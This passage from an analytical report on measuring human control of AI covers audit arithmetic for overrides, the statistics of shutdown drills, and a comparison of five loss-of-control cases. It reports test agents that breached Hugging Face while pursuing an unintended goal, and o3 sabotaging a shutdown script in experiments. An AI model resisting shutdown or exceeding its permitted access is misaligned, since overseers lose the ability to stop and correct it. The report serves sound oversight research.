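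1. Identify the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. One loss would be the theft of another company's data, and a dangerous condition would be test agents with access to the internet.
2. Map who can give commands to what, and what information comes back. Staff can stop a test, and a monitoring tool sends them alerts.
3. Consider how each command could go wrong. People might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it isn't, give it at the wrong time or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Here, staff might fail to stop the test.
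4. Look for reasons why that could happen. An alert about hacking might look like the test working.

That seems to be what happened on 27 June. An analysis in May could have raised the question of how staff would tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, although this is easy to work out afterwards, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim that the method finds every danger.

Barrett and colleagues list other reasons people may fail to act. They may depend on the system too much to turn it off, misunderstand how it works, or have incomplete or false information about it. They may also relax a safety rule because nothing has gone wrong for a while, even though that was only luck. These are all passive ways to lose control, and the indicators from the Institute for Security and Technology cover almost none of them.

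STPA identifies how control could fail, but not whether it has failed or how likely failure is. To find out whether control is failing, Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever somebody changes the system. They also count it as a warning sign if an organisation does neither.

So far their version covers only a simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains AI. They leave three cases for later work: people acting through an intermediary, controllers using AI themselves, and separate systems affecting each other. Only a fuller version would cover the Dutch regulator's reliance on the tax authority's letters, Claude's reviews of code written by Claude, and the interactions between trading programs in 2010.

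### Overriding 100 decisions out of 10,000

Organisations often count how many of a system's decisions people override, but this count alone doesn't show whether people are catching the system's mistakes. Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on 10,000 benefit claims and reviewers override 100 of them. The reviewers may have found every mistake in an excellent system, or missed most of the mistakes in a poor one.

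An independent audit can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose auditors recheck all 10,000 recommendations and find 500 wrong. Even if all 100 overrides corrected real errors, at least 400 wrong decisions took effect.

The reviewers may have done worse than that. If 60 of their overrides corrected an error and the other 40 replaced a right decision with a wrong one, they caught 12 per cent of the errors, and wrong decisions fell only from 500 to 480. This is much better than chance, since overriding 100 claims at random would have corrected about five errors, but it made very little difference to claimants as a whole.

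Few organisations could recheck every claim. If the auditors took a random sample of 400 and found 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent, or 300 to 800 of the 10,000. The reviewers' best possible score would then be between an eighth and a third. That range is wide, but it would still rule out the reviewers catching most errors.

The auditors should judge each claim before they see the system's recommendation, or they may defer to it as the reviewers did. They also need to check more than whether officials followed the rules. In the Dutch affair, an audit limited to that question could have found that a demand for €12,000 over a missing signature was correct.

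An agency could also insert recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject, as long as it stops the rest before they affect anyone. A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool accidentally provided a similar test. Planted errors test the reviewers directly, but only on the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

### Thirty successful shutdown drills

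Drills provide evidence about whether people can stop a system, but it takes many of them to show that failure is rare. Suppose a power company runs 30 drills and manages to shut down its AI controller every time. If the chance of failure is *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.095. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the company can rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent, but not one just below it. It would need about 300 successful drills in a row to rule out a rate above 1 per cent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

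The calculation also assumes that a drill resembles an emergency. In a drill, the staff usually know what is coming, the weather is mild and nobody will lose power if the staff hesitate. Barrett and colleagues' point about dependence applies here, because people who would press the button in a drill may not press it when doing so would black out a city.

The system may also behave differently than it did in drills. In Palisade Research experiments described by the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in some models. The tests were artificial, and newer models have since surpassed o3, but the results suggest that behavior can depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Thirty drills with the same wording may therefore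 reveal little about what would happen with different wording.

A short drill, such as turning the controller off for a minute, also shows only that the off command works. Running the grid without the controller for a week would show whether people can manage without it. Most organisations would find this longer test much harder to justify, and if they come to consider it too dangerous to try, that is evidence that they depend on the controller.

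### The five cases compared

The cases examined so far give different answers to the five questions about control.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who could see what the system did? | Who could stop it? | Could people undo the effects? | Could people manage without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advice | Usually the user | The user saw the replies, but not whether they were biased | The user | Not always, as with a message already sent | Most could |
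| Dutch childcare benefits | Politicians and the tax authority | Some staff, but not the reviewers, parents or regulator | The authority, ministers, parliament and the courts | The debts, but not the lost years | Yes |
| AI that helps build AI | The companies, under competitive pressure | Company staff, largely through monitors | The companies, or a government | Mostly, inside the companies | For days, at least |
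| Flash crash | Each firm for its own program, nobody for the market | Traders saw prices but not their causes | Each firm for its own program, the exchange for its contract | Most of the worst trades | For a few days |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, though the agents pursued another goal | Nobody saw all of it | OpenAI and Hugging Face, each in part | The damaged systems, but not the copying of data | Yes |

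In all five cases, somebody could still stop the system, so none was a full loss of control. The more common problem was that the people who could stop it did not realize they needed to.

The cases differ most in whether the people who could stop the system were also the ones it harmed. A chatbot user is usually both. The Dutch families depended on officials who lost nothing by not acting, and Hugging Face could cut the agents off to protect itself but could not end the test. The time people had to act also varied, from seconds in 2010 to years in the Netherlands, where nobody with the power to act used it.

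The Hugging Face case is the only one in which AI systems clearly replaced the goal people had set. The trading programs and the Dutch model did roughly what their owners wanted, so a search for misbehaving AI would have missed them, but they still contributed to results that almost nobody would have chosen.

These five cases cannot show how common full loss of control is, because each became known only after somebody noticed and investigated it. A system that people could neither see nor stop would be much less likely to appear in such a table.

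### What would count for and against

Full loss and gradual loss need different kinds of evidence. To show that nobody can stop a system, investigators would have to rule out every realistic way of stopping it. One failed attempt shows only that one group could not stop it in one way. But a single successful shutdown under realistic conditions, with people still getting what they need, would show that full loss had not happened in that domain by that date. Gradual loss is a trend, so investigators have to repeat the same measurement for years, preferably starting before people hand over the work.

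| Type of loss | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss in infrastructure | Operators, the supplier and the government all try to stop or redirect the system and fail. Or they could stop it, but a replacement would take longer than people can go without the service. | In an unannounced test, staff shut the system down and keep the service running by other means. |
| Full loss in decisions | Ministers change a policy or courts overturn decisions, but the system's decisions still take effect and nobody can prevent this. | Overturned decisions stay overturned, and a new policy changes outcomes that people can measure independently. |
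| Gradual loss in infrastructure | Restoring the service by hand takes longer in each drill, fewer staff know how, or managers cancel drills as too disruptive. | Recovery times stay the same or fall, new staff learn the manual work, and the operator can change supplier. |
| Gradual loss in decisions | Reviewers catch a falling share of planted errors, or auditors come to rely on the system they are auditing. | Reviewers keep catching a similar share, can explain decisions without the system, and sometimes get its goals changed. |

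Evidence about infrastructure is easier to collect than evidence about decisions, because people can agree on whether the water is running, while they may dispute whether a refused benefit was a mistake. A failed infrastructure test is more dangerous, however, so operators may have to begin with one district or a few hours and accept weaker evidence.

Several common observations would be weak evidence for either side. A high share of AI-made decisions shows delegation, but people may still be able to take those decisions back. Years without an incident could mean good control, good luck or poor reporting. A fall in the number of times human reviewers override a system is also ambiguous. If overrides drop from 100 to 50 while the system's errors drop from 500 to 250, the reviewers may be catching the same share of errors as before. If the system still makes 500 errors, the most they could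 have caught has fallen from 100 to 50.

Evidence from one organisation at a time could also miss a loss of control that spreads across many, which is the concern behind gradual disempowerment. A hospital might pass a week-long drill without its AI system by borrowing nurses from the hospital across town. If both hospitals use the same system and it fails in both at once, neither will have nurses to lend. Both would have to run the drill in the same week to find out whether they could cope.
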